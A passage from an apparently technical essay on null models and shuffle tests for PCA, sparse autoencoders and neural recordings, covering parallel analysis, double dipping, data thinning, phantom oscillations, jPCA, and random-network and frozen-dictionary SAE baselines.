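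The problem is worst with few samples. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies PCA to the benchmark scores of language models. For the four models in the most recent period, scored on four benchmarks, the second eigenvalue is 1.88. Under the Kaiser criterion, that would count as a second kind of ability, but Krakauer considers four models too few to confirm it. Once the analyst subtracts the means, four models can give at most three components. Their eigenvalues must add up to at least 4, so they average at least 1.33 even if the scores are unrelated.

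Horn generated random tables of the same size and kept only the components whose eigenvalues exceeded the average from the random tables. Later versions replaced the average with a high percentile, and in 1992 Buja and Eyuboglu replaced the simulated numbers with shuffles of each unit's own values. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2019) describes a common form that uses 19 shuffles. The analyst keeps the first component if its singular value (the square root of its energy) is larger than the top singular value of every shuffled table, then compares the second singular value with the second from each shuffled table, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails. For the first component, this is a test at the 0.05 level, since 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05.

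Parallel analysis had done well in simulations for decades before Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that it should work for large tables. The proof models the data as signal plus noise. If the noise is independent across units and samples, and each unit's noise has the same distribution in every sample, shuffling leaves the noise's overall behaviour unchanged. Shuffling also spreads the signal, which was concentrated in a few components, over many weak ones. The top eigenvalue of the shuffled table is therefore close to that of the noise alone, and any component clearly above that level stands out.

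The proof requires many units, and each component must involve more than a few of them. A component confined to one unit survives the shuffle because reordering a row doesn't change its energy. In Dobriban's simulations with 300 units, a component spread over 6 of them was enough. The method often failed with 3 units but worked with 10.

### Small components behind large ones

The signal also has to be fairly weak. A strong component is easy to find, but shuffling turns its energy into noise, which raises the threshold for all the other components.

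The earlier example had 50 units and 200 samples, with noise of variance 1. Now the data also contain a component that adds variance 9 to every unit and a second, unrelated component with an eigenvalue of about 10. The second is far above 2.25, the top eigenvalue expected from the noise alone. But each unit now has a variance of a little over 10, and shuffling removes the correlations between units, so all of that variance acts as noise and the top shuffled eigenvalue is about 23. Parallel analysis therefore keeps the first component and misses the second. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation would not help, because it shrinks the second component's eigenvalue as well as the threshold.

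Dobriban calls this shadowing. In a simulation with 500 samples and 300 units, he held one component's strength at 6 and increased the other's. Parallel analysis detected both components until the stronger one reached about 25, and above 35 it consistently detected only one. Shadowing is likely in language-model activations too, because Delisle and Tan found that a single direction can hold most of the variance.

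The obvious remedy is to subtract each component after accepting it and then recalculate the threshold from what remains. Dobriban and Owen call this deflation. They also replace the shuffles with a direct calculation of the noise level, which made the method 10 to 15 times faster in their tests. Deflation worked well in their simulations but failed badly on real genetic data from 1,043 people and 9,730 positions on chromosome 22:

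| method | components kept |
|---|---|
| parallel analysis with shuffles | 212 |
| calculated threshold | 122 |
| calculated threshold with deflation | 1,042 |
| deflation with a stricter threshold | 4 |

Each subtraction lowered the threshold enough to admit the next component, until none of the data remained. The stricter threshold keeps a component only if there are enough data to estimate its direction well. Dobriban and Owen found visible groupings of people in at least the first eight components, so 4 is probably too low, and they believe nobody could estimate 122 or 212 components well. Analysts who report a number of components from parallel analysis should therefore say which version they used.

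A different error occurs when a few samples are much noisier than the rest. Shuffling spreads their noise evenly over all the samples, which tends to lower the top eigenvalue, so the threshold is too low and noise can pass it. *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension* (2025) describes the resulting loss of accuracy as dramatic. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) proposes leaving every value in place and reversing the sign of a random half of them. This breaks up the signal but keeps noisy samples noisy, if the noise is symmetric around zero.

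Jha (2026) writes in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* that sign flips and deflation remain vulnerable to shadowing, and that extreme values in the noise also distort the threshold. Jha replaces each value with its rank within its unit before shuffling, and proves that this finds the right number of components under weaker conditions. Ranking should help with extreme values, but it seems less likely to help in the 50-unit example, where the large component determines most of the ranks as well as most of the variance.

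Neural networks pose a further difficulty because the coordinates of an activation vector are partly arbitrary, whereas brain cells and US states are separate things. An engineer can often rotate the coordinates, so that each new one is a mixture of old ones, and adjust the network's weights to keep its outputs the same. The rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues of the original activations, but it does change the eigenvalues obtained after shuffling. Karasan constructs a case in which parallel analysis finds no components when a pattern lies in one coordinate, but finds one component after a rotation spreads the pattern over three coordinates.

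Karasan then rotated the activations of five small language models. In a control that isolated the effect of the threshold, 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed. The changes were usually small, with a median of 2 components out of about 39 in the main experiment. Even so, they changed a median of 26 per cent of the verdicts from a score meant to show whether a text contained the evidence for an answer. Rerunning the shuffles with new random numbers changed none of the verdicts. Karasan also proves that no method can both preserve each coordinate's values and remove the correlations if it uses only the data and gives consistent results under every rotation. A shuffle of activations therefore tests for dependence among the coordinates in one particular set.

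### Double dipping

Shuffling a fitted A is a form of double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 42 per cent of them. To show the harm it can do, they used all of their data to select the most responsive locations in a brain region, then split the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier identified which task a person was doing with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the locations without using the test data, accuracy on the task fell to chance, while accuracy on the type of object the person was viewing fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant.

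Analysts can make the same mistake when they test which units belong to a component of a factorisation. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, simulated 500 identical cells with five genes, sorted the cells into two clusters, and tested whether each gene differed between the clusters. There were no real clusters, but all five p-values were small because the algorithm had placed the boundary where the genes happened to differ most.

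The bias is worst when the structure is weak. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) calculated ordinary 90 per cent confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. Only 37 per cent of the intervals contained the true value when there were no real clusters. This rose to 91 per cent when the clusters were strong, because the algorithm then found the same groups regardless of the noise.

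Refitting after every shuffle accounts for double dipping by giving the shuffled tables the same unfair advantage as the original, so the advantage cancels out of the comparison. The jackstraw, introduced by Chung and Storey in 2015, applies this idea to single units. It shuffles one unit's values across samples, refits the factorisation, and measures how strongly the shuffled unit is related to the new component. Repeating this shows how strong a relationship the fit creates by itself. Testing 50 units with 1,000 shuffles each takes 50,000 fits, which is feasible for PCA but impractical for a large SAE. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues write the method's p-value as b/B, so it also needs Phipson and Smyth's correction.

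### Alternatives to shuffling

Another approach is to keep the data for fitting separate from the data for testing. Holding out units does this, but *Noise2Self* notes that holding out samples does not. When units are held out, however, each is tested against components learned without it, and different held-out sets give different components. *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) adds that splitting a time series leaves the two parts sharing information, because neighbouring moments are not independent. It also points out that an analyst who splits the 50 US states can draw conclusions only about the states left out of the fit.

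Data thinning avoids both problems by splitting every count in the table. Suppose a brain cell fires 12 times in some interval. The analyst tosses a coin for each spike to assign it to the first table or the second, which might give 7 and 5. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at some underlying rate, the two tables are statistically independent given those rates. The analyst can then fit components to the first table and test them on the second, and both tables include every unit and every sample. But each table has only about half the counts, so weak components are harder to detect.

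For measurements with Gaussian noise, the analyst halves each value, then adds a random number to one half and subtracts it from the other. The halves are independent if the random number's variance is exactly a quarter of the noise variance. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose the data contain two equally large groups with means of −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1. The correct noise variance is 1, but an analyst who does not yet know about the groups will measure an overall variance of 5. If the analyst uses a quarter of 5 as the random number's variance, the two halves will have a correlation of −0.67 within each group. If the algorithm then wrongly splits one of the groups in two, the difference it found by chance in the first half will reappear, reversed,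 in the second, and the test result will be significant.

The analyst can't choose the right variance without already knowing the groups, which the analysis was meant to find. Factorisations have the same problem, because a unit's total variance includes the variance contributed by the components. The problem doesn't arise for Poisson counts, because their variance equals their mean. Real counts often have a variance greater than their mean, and thinning them requires an estimate of the excess.

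Selective inference uses all the data for both fitting and testing, and corrects the p-value by comparing the result only with data sets that would have led the analyst to test the same hypothesis. If a clustering algorithm always exaggerates differences, the comparison includes that exaggeration. The correction requires a mathematical description of all those data sets. Statisticians have worked this out for some forms of clustering and regression, but have to derive it for each new method. Dharamshi and colleagues add that the analyst must specify the whole procedure in advance, and that exact results usually need Gaussian data. In some problems the correction is so severe that the test can hardly detect anything.

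## Choosing what a shuffle preserves

The valid test in the previous section reorders each unit's samples separately and refits the factorisation. A small p-value then means that the data contain something the shuffle destroyed. This could be the relationship between units that the analyst is looking for, but it could also be each unit's smoothness over time, which the same shuffle destroys. Berger, Borgelt and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Identification of Assembly Neurons within Massively Parallel Spike Trains*, point out that choosing how to randomise the data also chooses the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is too narrow, a property the analyst isn't studying can produce a significant result, and brain recordings have several such properties.

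### Large components from unrelated walks

Suppose each unit is a random walk, in which every value equals the previous one plus a random step, and the units have nothing to do with each other. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that for a long walk with many units, principal component k holds a share of the variance equal to

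6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore holds about 61 per cent, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. The first 12 together hold about 95 per cent.

The random steps contain waves of every frequency in equal amounts. Adding up the steps to make a walk makes slow waves larger than fast ones, because a slow wave accumulates for longer before it reverses. A wave's size is therefore proportional to 1/k and its energy to 1/k². Over all k, these energies add up to π²/6, which gives the formula.

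The traces are also orderly, with trace k close to cos(πkt/T), where t is the sample number. The first trace therefore goes through half a cycle during the recording and the second through a full cycle. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. An analyst could easily interpret the first trace as progress through a task and the second as a process that peaks halfway.

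Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the curves on a simulated walk with 10,000 units and 1,000 samples. In a table of that size, reordering each unit's samples separately would cut the first component's share of the variance from 61 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Parallel analysis would therefore accept the component, although the units are independent. A better null model for random walks reorders each unit's steps and adds them up again. The shuffled units are then still random walks, and their first component also explains about 61 per cent of the variance.

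Real signals rarely wander without limit. If each unit tends to return to a central value, the large components eventually shrink, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find that such a process at first behaves like an unconstrained random walk, so a short recording could look like one too. They also applied PCA to the weights of two image classifiers during training, and the component sizes resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. A smooth curve in a PCA plot of training is therefore weak evidence that the network passed through distinct stages.

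Shinn described a related effect in 2023 under the name phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that PCA produces oscillating components when signals are smooth, or when similar signals occur at slightly different times. For example, suppose every brain cell responds with the same bump of activity f(t), but with a different small delay s. Then

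f(t − s) ≈ f(t) − s f′(t) + ½s² f″(t).

The cells differ in how much of each term they contain. The bump f has one peak, its slope f′ has a peak and a trough, and f″ has one more swing. PCA will find components much like these, so the later traces will appear to oscillate even though no cell does. The dependence between the cells is real here, but an oscillating mechanism would be the wrong explanation.

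### Nonsense correlations

Drift can also create a false link between a component and something outside the brain. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Both the neurons' activity and the price changed slowly. Standard tests treat successive samples as independent, so they count a chance match between two slow trends as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence.

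The essay describes how this can happen in an ordinary experiment where a mouse sees stimuli on its left or right, and the more likely side changes every 100 trials or so. If the first 100 trials are a "left" block and the electrode then drifts away from a neuron, the neuron will seem to respond to left blocks. A standard test treats each trial as separate evidence, even though the neuron's signal changed only once.

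The remedy is to generate pseudosessions, which pair the unchanged recording with a new sequence of blocks drawn by the same random rule as the original. Repeating this many times shows how strongly the recording correlates with sequences the mouse never experienced. A neuron that disappears from the recording after 100 trials will correlate with many of these sequences about as strongly as with the real one, so its p-value won't be small.

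The same test works for a component. The analyst compares the component's trace with the real blocks, then with the blocks from each pseudosession. As with the brain-region labels in the previous section, the analyst doesn't need to refit anything if the blocks weren't used in the fit.

Pseudosessions require a variable that the experimenter randomised. For spontaneous behaviour, such as running, The Transmitter suggests swapping whole records of behaviour between sessions. If mice generally slow down towards the end of a session, the swapped records will contain the same trend, so the trend alone will not produce a significant result. This method needs many sessions. Four sessions can be matched in only 24 ways, so p cannot be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04.

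### Five ways to shuffle a recording

Analysts who want to test relationships between units have several shuffles to choose from. Each leaves at least one dull explanation open.

| shuffle | what it keeps | what it breaks | a dull cause of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| reorder samples separately in each unit | each unit's values | smoothness and all links between units | units that are smooth but unrelated |
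| shift each unit circularly by a random amount | each unit's values and almost all of its time course | the relative timing of units | drift, or a shared response to the task |
| reorder whole time bins, with all units together | which units are active together | order in time | smoothness of any kind |
| swap entries while keeping row and column totals | each unit's total and each sample's total | which units are active together | units that are active in different parts of the recording |
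| reassign each unit's responses to other trials | each unit's typical response within a trial | coordination within single trials | drift from trial to trial |

A circular shift moves the end of a series to the beginning, so 1, 2, 3, 4 might become 4, 1, 2, 3. This preserves smoothness except where the old end meets the old beginning, where a drifting unit can have a large jump. If the units are independent random walks, circular shifts lower the first component's share from 61 to about 30 per cent, so the test still rejects when it should not. Circular shifts are much safer for signals that fluctuate around a constant level.

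Reordering whole time bins is the column shuffle from the previous section, which can test only methods that use the order of the samples. Lang, La Camera and Fontanini (2023) used one such method, a hidden Markov model, in *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*. This model resembles a factorisation in which exactly one component, called a state, is active at a time. They recorded small groups of neurons in the taste cortex of mice that had learned to lick left or right depending on what they tasted. Four of the states they found reflected whether the taste was sweet or bitter, and 15 reflected the left or right decision.

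When Lang and colleagues shuffled the labels for the taste the mouse had received, they found almost no such states, which is evidence that the activity carried information about the task. They then applied circular shifts and a shuffle of whole time bins, refitting the model each time, and the number of states fell only modestly. Each neuron's own firing rate may have contained enough information to produce the states, so they are weak evidence that the neurons coordinated.

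The order of the states did depend on the original timing. In the real data, states for taste tended to come first, then states for the side the taste indicated, then states for the action. Neither shuffle reproduced this sequence. This is unsurprising because both shuffles move activity in time, but it shows that the model doesn't automatically produce the sequence from whatever data it receives.

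Swaps that keep row and column totals are useful when some units, or some moments, are more active than others. Suppose cell A fires in event 1 but not event 2, and cell B fires in event 2 but not event 1. Moving A's spike to event 2 and B's to event 1 changes which other cells each one fires with, but each cell still fires once and each event still contains one spike from the pair. Repeating such swaps many times scrambles which cells fire together.

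In *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain*, Castelli, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues (2025) used surrogates with these totals to study ripples, which are brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus during sleep and rest. They trained a classifier to tell two types of ripple apart based on which cells fired. It beat chance even on the surrogates, because cells fire more in one type than in the other (in one region, the average peak rates were about 22 and 13 spikes per second). The classifier did better still on the real combinations of cells. That further gain measures what the combinations add, which a comparison with chance alone would have mixed with the effect of firing rates.

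Analysts can also adjust a simple shuffle to account for a known confound. Berger and colleagues wanted to know whether a particular neuron fired in synchrony with others. Moving only that neuron's spikes to random times preserves the relationships among the remaining neurons. But if the whole population becomes more active for a while, the neuron will seem synchronised with the others just because they all fired more. Berger and colleagues also describe a version in which a spike is more likely to land in a time bin where many neurons fired. Adding a constant to every bin's count weakens this bias, and a very large constant brings back the plain shuffle.

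### Surrogates that keep the covariances

In 2017 Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a null model that preserves much more, called tensor maximum entropy. It applies to a three-way table of neurons, times and conditions, where a condition might be the word a person is saying. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the means and three sets of covariances: between neurons, between times and between conditions.
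2. Generate random tables that match all of these on average and are otherwise as random as possible.
3. Run the complete analysis on each random table and compare the results with the original.

Preserving the covariances between times keeps the surrogate responses smooth. Preserving those between neurons keeps the patterns the neurons share, and preserving those between conditions keeps responses to similar conditions similar. The surrogates have no other coordination, such as a rule by which the population's current state determines its next state.

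Researchers have used this method to test claims about rotations in motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. They first reduce the recordings to a few principal components. They then use a method called jPCA to fit a rule in which the rate of change at each moment depends on the current state in a way that allows only rotation. In two dimensions the rule is

dx/dt = −ωy, dy/dt = ωx,

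which describes motion in a circle at speed ω. The R² of the fit is the fraction of the moment-to-moment change that the rule explains.

Delayed bumps could produce something similar without any such rule, because a bump plotted against its own slope traces a loop. Experts disagree about how serious this is. Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, write that jPCA does not find rotations where none exist, while Dyer and Kording cite a study from the same year that found it does. Testing against surrogates is safer than trusting the method.

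Stavisky and colleagues did run that test on recordings from two people with paralysis as they spoke short words, using 1,000 surrogates for each person. For one participant, rotation explained 61 per cent of the change across six components, significantly more than in the surrogates. For the other, it explained 15 per cent, which was not significant. They attribute the difference to the second participant's weaker signals. That is plausible, since the spoken words could also be identified less accurately from that participant's recordings, but the evidence for rotation during speech still comes from one person.

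Passing a surrogate test doesn't show which mechanism produced the rotations. Many neuroscientists had taken rotations as a sign that motor cortex generates movement patterns through its own internal connections. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, tested this interpretation with artificial neural networks that controlled a simulated arm and received feedback about its position. When a force pushed the arm away, a network with recurrent connections, which let units in the same layer influence each other, had an R² of 0.55, compared with a median of 0.27 for its surrogates. A network trained without recurrent connections had an R² of 0.43, which was also significant (p = 0.02).

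The rotation in the second network came from the feedback, since the network could not have generated it internally. The feedback produces a rotation because an arm's position and velocity trace a loop as the arm moves away and returns. Kalidindi and colleagues also found significant rotations in monkeys' motor cortex and in areas that process sensation. Smoothness alone therefore does not explain the rotations, but they are consistent with at least two accounts of what motor cortex does.

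An effect can also be significant but very small. When the simulated arm followed a target moving at constant speed, rotation explained 13 per cent of the change in the recurrent network, and the test was still significant.

Comparisons between recordings should also account for the number of units, because it affects the fit. In a simulated reaching task, the R² of the rotational fit was 0.70 for the network's 500 units and 0.35 for the angles and speeds of the arm's two joints. The difference was no longer significant (p = 0.49) when Kalidindi and colleagues drew small sets of units to match the number of joint signals. Muscle activity still rotated significantly less than equally small sets of units. The team also found the maximum-entropy test unreliable with fewer than 30 signals, so they did not use it for the joints or muscles.

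The same concern about low-level features applies to components that follow a task variable, because with many neurons and smooth activity, some weighted sum of the neurons will follow almost any variable fairly well. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) recorded 68 and 342 units from two monkeys that could hold their gaze steady to earn juice. They found weighted sums that followed the size of the offer, the monkey's choice and the expected reward. These sums followed their variables more closely, and stayed stable for longer, than the population's smoothness and number of dimensions would predict.

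### Shuffling one input of a decoder

When a model has several inputs, the analyst must also decide which to shuffle. In *MERIT*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) studied decoders that identify which of four people a listener is attending to. A hearing aid could use such a decoder to amplify that person's voice. The decoder receives the four voices and an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. It can also receive eye movements, head movements and video of the scene.

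A common control shuffles the labels, here the correct answers. Alavi and Williamson argue that this can hide a serious fault. In their data, the attended voice had a slightly different sound quality, and a simple classifier given only the voices was correct 56 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Shuffling the labels would reduce that classifier to chance too, so it would appear to have decoded something from the listener.

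The researchers instead paired each stretch of audio with the EEG from another stretch, keeping the voices and the correct answer in place. This shuffle did not change any of the decisions of an existing decoder with 50 per cent accuracy, so the decoder was not using the EEG at all. After the researchers adjusted the voices to have identical distributions of loudness values, its accuracy fell to 28 per cent.

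Shuffling all the listener's signals together can hide a different problem. Alavi and Williamson compared their own decoder with and without the additional inputs:

| | EEG only | all five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| accuracy after shuffling every input | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| drop from the joint shuffle | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| EEG's Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The joint shuffle suggests that the second decoder makes better use of data from the listener. But the EEG's Shapley value, calculated by shuffling every possible subset of the inputs, fell by almost half. The largest value, 0.29, was for the part of the scene the listener was looking at, so the decoder could fail when someone listens to one person while looking at another.

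Alavi and Williamson conclude that the decoder relies less on the brain, but some of the fall could come from the way Shapley values divide shared information. Suppose the EEG and gaze each add 0.40 to accuracy alone, and together they add 0.55. The EEG's Shapley value is the average of the 0.40 it adds alone and the 0.15 it adds to gaze, or 0.275, even though the decoder can still get 0.40 from the EEG when gaze is uninformative. The decoder's accuracy with only the EEG intact would help to distinguish neglect of the EEG from overlap with gaze.

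Drift could also explain this result. The listener attends to the same person throughout a trial, so a decoder that identifies the trial from some slow feature of the EEG can use it to infer who that person is. Shuffling the EEG removes both this cue and the brain's response to speech. To rule out drift, Alavi and Williamson made the decoder choose between three moments of the same person's speech from the same trial, and the EEG still added 0.22 to accuracy.

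They also restricted the decoder to brain activity from either after or before each sound. Activity after the sound contributed 0.22 and activity before it 0.10, as one would expect if much of the signal were a response to the sound. On two older datasets, their decoder was over 81 per cent accurate, but it scored the same using activity from before the sound as from after it, so they do not count those results as brain decoding.

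### When the null model keeps too much

A shuffle that preserves more of the data can rule out more of these uninteresting explanations, but if it also preserves the structure of interest, the test cannot detect that structure. Suppose ten cells all fire in five events and all stay silent in five others. Only one table of zeros and ones has those row and column totals, so a shuffle that preserves the totals cannot change the data. The p-value is therefore 1, even though the cells are perfectly synchronised.

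Trial shuffling can also miss real groups of cells, as Berger and colleagues warn. If a stimulus makes a group fire together at exactly the same moment in every trial, exchanging trials leaves their synchrony intact. Maximum-entropy surrogates are likewise unsuitable for testing the size of principal components, which depends only on the covariances between units. The surrogates preserve those covariances on average, so even a very strong component will not stand out from the components in the surrogates.

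Berger and colleagues doubt that any null model for synchronised groups can avoid both false positives and false negatives, because some data without such groups look almost exactly like data with them. They chose simple shuffles to screen many neurons before a more detailed analysis. A later test could remove neurons included by mistake but could not recover those wrongly discarded.

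## Randomised networks and frozen dictionaries as null models

To test whether a network learned its components, a researcher can replace the learned weights with random ones, feed in the same inputs, and apply the same factorisation to the new activations. If the resulting components look as good as the trained network's, then the appearance of the trained network's components is not evidence that it learned them. This control takes a few lines of code in an artificial network, but it is impossible in a mouse, because nobody can give the animal a brain that has learned nothing and repeat the recording.

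A randomised network is in one way a stricter null model than shuffled activations. It preserves many of the correlations between units that shuffling breaks, because all its units still respond to the same inputs. If components from the trained network outperform those from the randomised one, the difference is therefore evidence about what training added.

### Shuffling the weights within each layer

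Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a null model of this kind to look for modules in image classifiers. A module is a group of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. They sorted each network's neurons into 12 groups and calculated the fraction of each group's connection strength that leads outside it. The sum of these fractions, called the n-cut, is 0 if no connection crosses between groups and 12 if every connection does.

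They then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and regrouped the neurons of every shuffled network from scratch. The shuffle keeps each layer's weights, including the zeros, but changes which neurons they connect. The table shows how many networks out of five had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles. The first number is before pruning, which removed 90 per cent of the weights, and the second is after. L1 and L2 are training penalties on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights.

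| network and dataset | no penalty | dropout | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, MNIST digits | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| small convolutional, MNIST digits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Filan and colleagues also tested six larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-v3, had a lower n-cut than 99 of its 100 shuffles.

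Modules were therefore common in some kinds of network and absent in others, and the effect was small even where it was reliable. In the pruned digit classifiers without a penalty, an average of 74 per cent of a group's connection strength led outside the group, compared with about 77 per cent in the shuffles. The results also depended on the number of groups, and with two groups instead of 12, none of 40 pruned networks was more modular than all its shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, used four groups and 320 shuffles. Without dropout, seven of ten networks were more modular than all their shuffles on MNIST, ten of ten on Fashion-MNIST and one of ten on CIFAR-10. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all their shuffles.

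Beating the shuffles shows that training arranged the weights, but the arrangement need not reflect anything about the world. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks without dropout to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random pixels. All ten beat their shuffles, and their average n-cut of 8.75 was slightly lower than the digit classifiers' 8.88. None of the 20 networks trained on 60,000 random images, which were too many to memorise, beat their shuffles, so modules appeared only when the networks could learn the noise.

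### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on several layers of five versions of each Pythia language model, with model sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and in their other weights.

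| version | embeddings | other weights |
|---|---|---|
| trained | learned | learned |
| randomised except embeddings | learned | random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| fully randomised | random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| initial | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| noise control | new random vector each time a token appears | learned |

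To measure interpretability, they took 100 latents from each SAE and gave a language model some of the texts that activated each latent most. The language model wrote a short explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in new examples. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

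In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The trained version had a larger advantage in the smallest models. The randomised versions were also much closer to the trained one than to the noise control in explained variance and in the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change this.

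The interpretability score also failed to detect a poor SAE. When Heap and colleagues allowed only two latents per unit and four active latents per token, reconstruction became clearly worse, but the score stayed about the same.

One measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, −Σp log₂p, where p is the share of the activation that falls on each token. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

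One latent from a fully randomised model was active on the token "Christian", both in the name Hans Christian Andersen and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions. These latents detect a string of letters regardless of its meaning, and a judge can easily predict when they will be active. By contrast, one latent from the trained model was active on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

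High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the noise control had consistently high entropy and its latents were unintelligible. The trained model differed in that some of its latents were spread over many tokens yet easy to explain. An average interpretability score does not show this difference, because a latent for a single token can score as well as a latent for a concept.

### Why random networks contain real components

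Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the sparse structure they found. The first is that the input already has it, and random layers pass it on. Suppose the inputs to a layer are AΦ, and the layer multiplies them by a random matrix W. The result is

W(AΦ) = (WA)Φ.

The multiplication changes only the unit profiles, not the traces. If a trace marks every appearance of the word "tasks", it will still do so afterwards, so an SAE might recover it from a network that has learned nothing about tasks.

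Real layers also apply a nonlinear step, so the second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues tested this by passing artificial data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. The artificial data came from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with only about five features active at a time. Before the network, SAEs could describe the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, so the network had given even the noise some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues do not settle which explanation matters more in language models.

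The noise control favours the first explanation for the interpretability scores. That network had all its learned layers, but each token had a different vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. Any sparsity the layers create was apparently not enough to make latents interpretable without consistent information about the words. This evidence is indirect, because the layers were trained and random ones might behave differently.

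If the first explanation is right, a tie between a trained and a random network is stronger evidence against the metric than against the components. The "Christian" latent is valid as a dependence claim, because the units do vary together when that token appears. It also has some support as a generation claim, since the token helped produce the activations. But its high score doesn't show that training created it. The tie also doesn't mean that the trained network's latents are equally shallow, and the entropy results suggest that some of them aren't. Heap and colleagues likewise conclude only that high average scores do not establish that an SAE has found learned computations.

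### Random dictionaries on trained networks

Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach. They kept the trained network and made either the decoder or the encoder of the SAE random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
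- The frozen encoder has random weights that never change, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They ran these baselines on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. In their headline comparisons, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. The interpretability score is how accurately a language model predicts, from a short description of a latent, whether a text will activate it. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies something about a text, such as its language or sentiment. Guessing would score about 0.5 on both of these tests.

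Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, the analyst replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

The headline figures come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder supplies the interpretability and editing scores, while the fully frozen decoder supplies the probing score. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, as the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

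| SAE | explained variance | probing | causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| frozen decoder, directions matching the data's covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
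| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

A cosine of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it leaves plenty of room for learning. If r is the starting direction, the decoder can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to r. This has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore put 0.6 of the direction's length wherever it likes.

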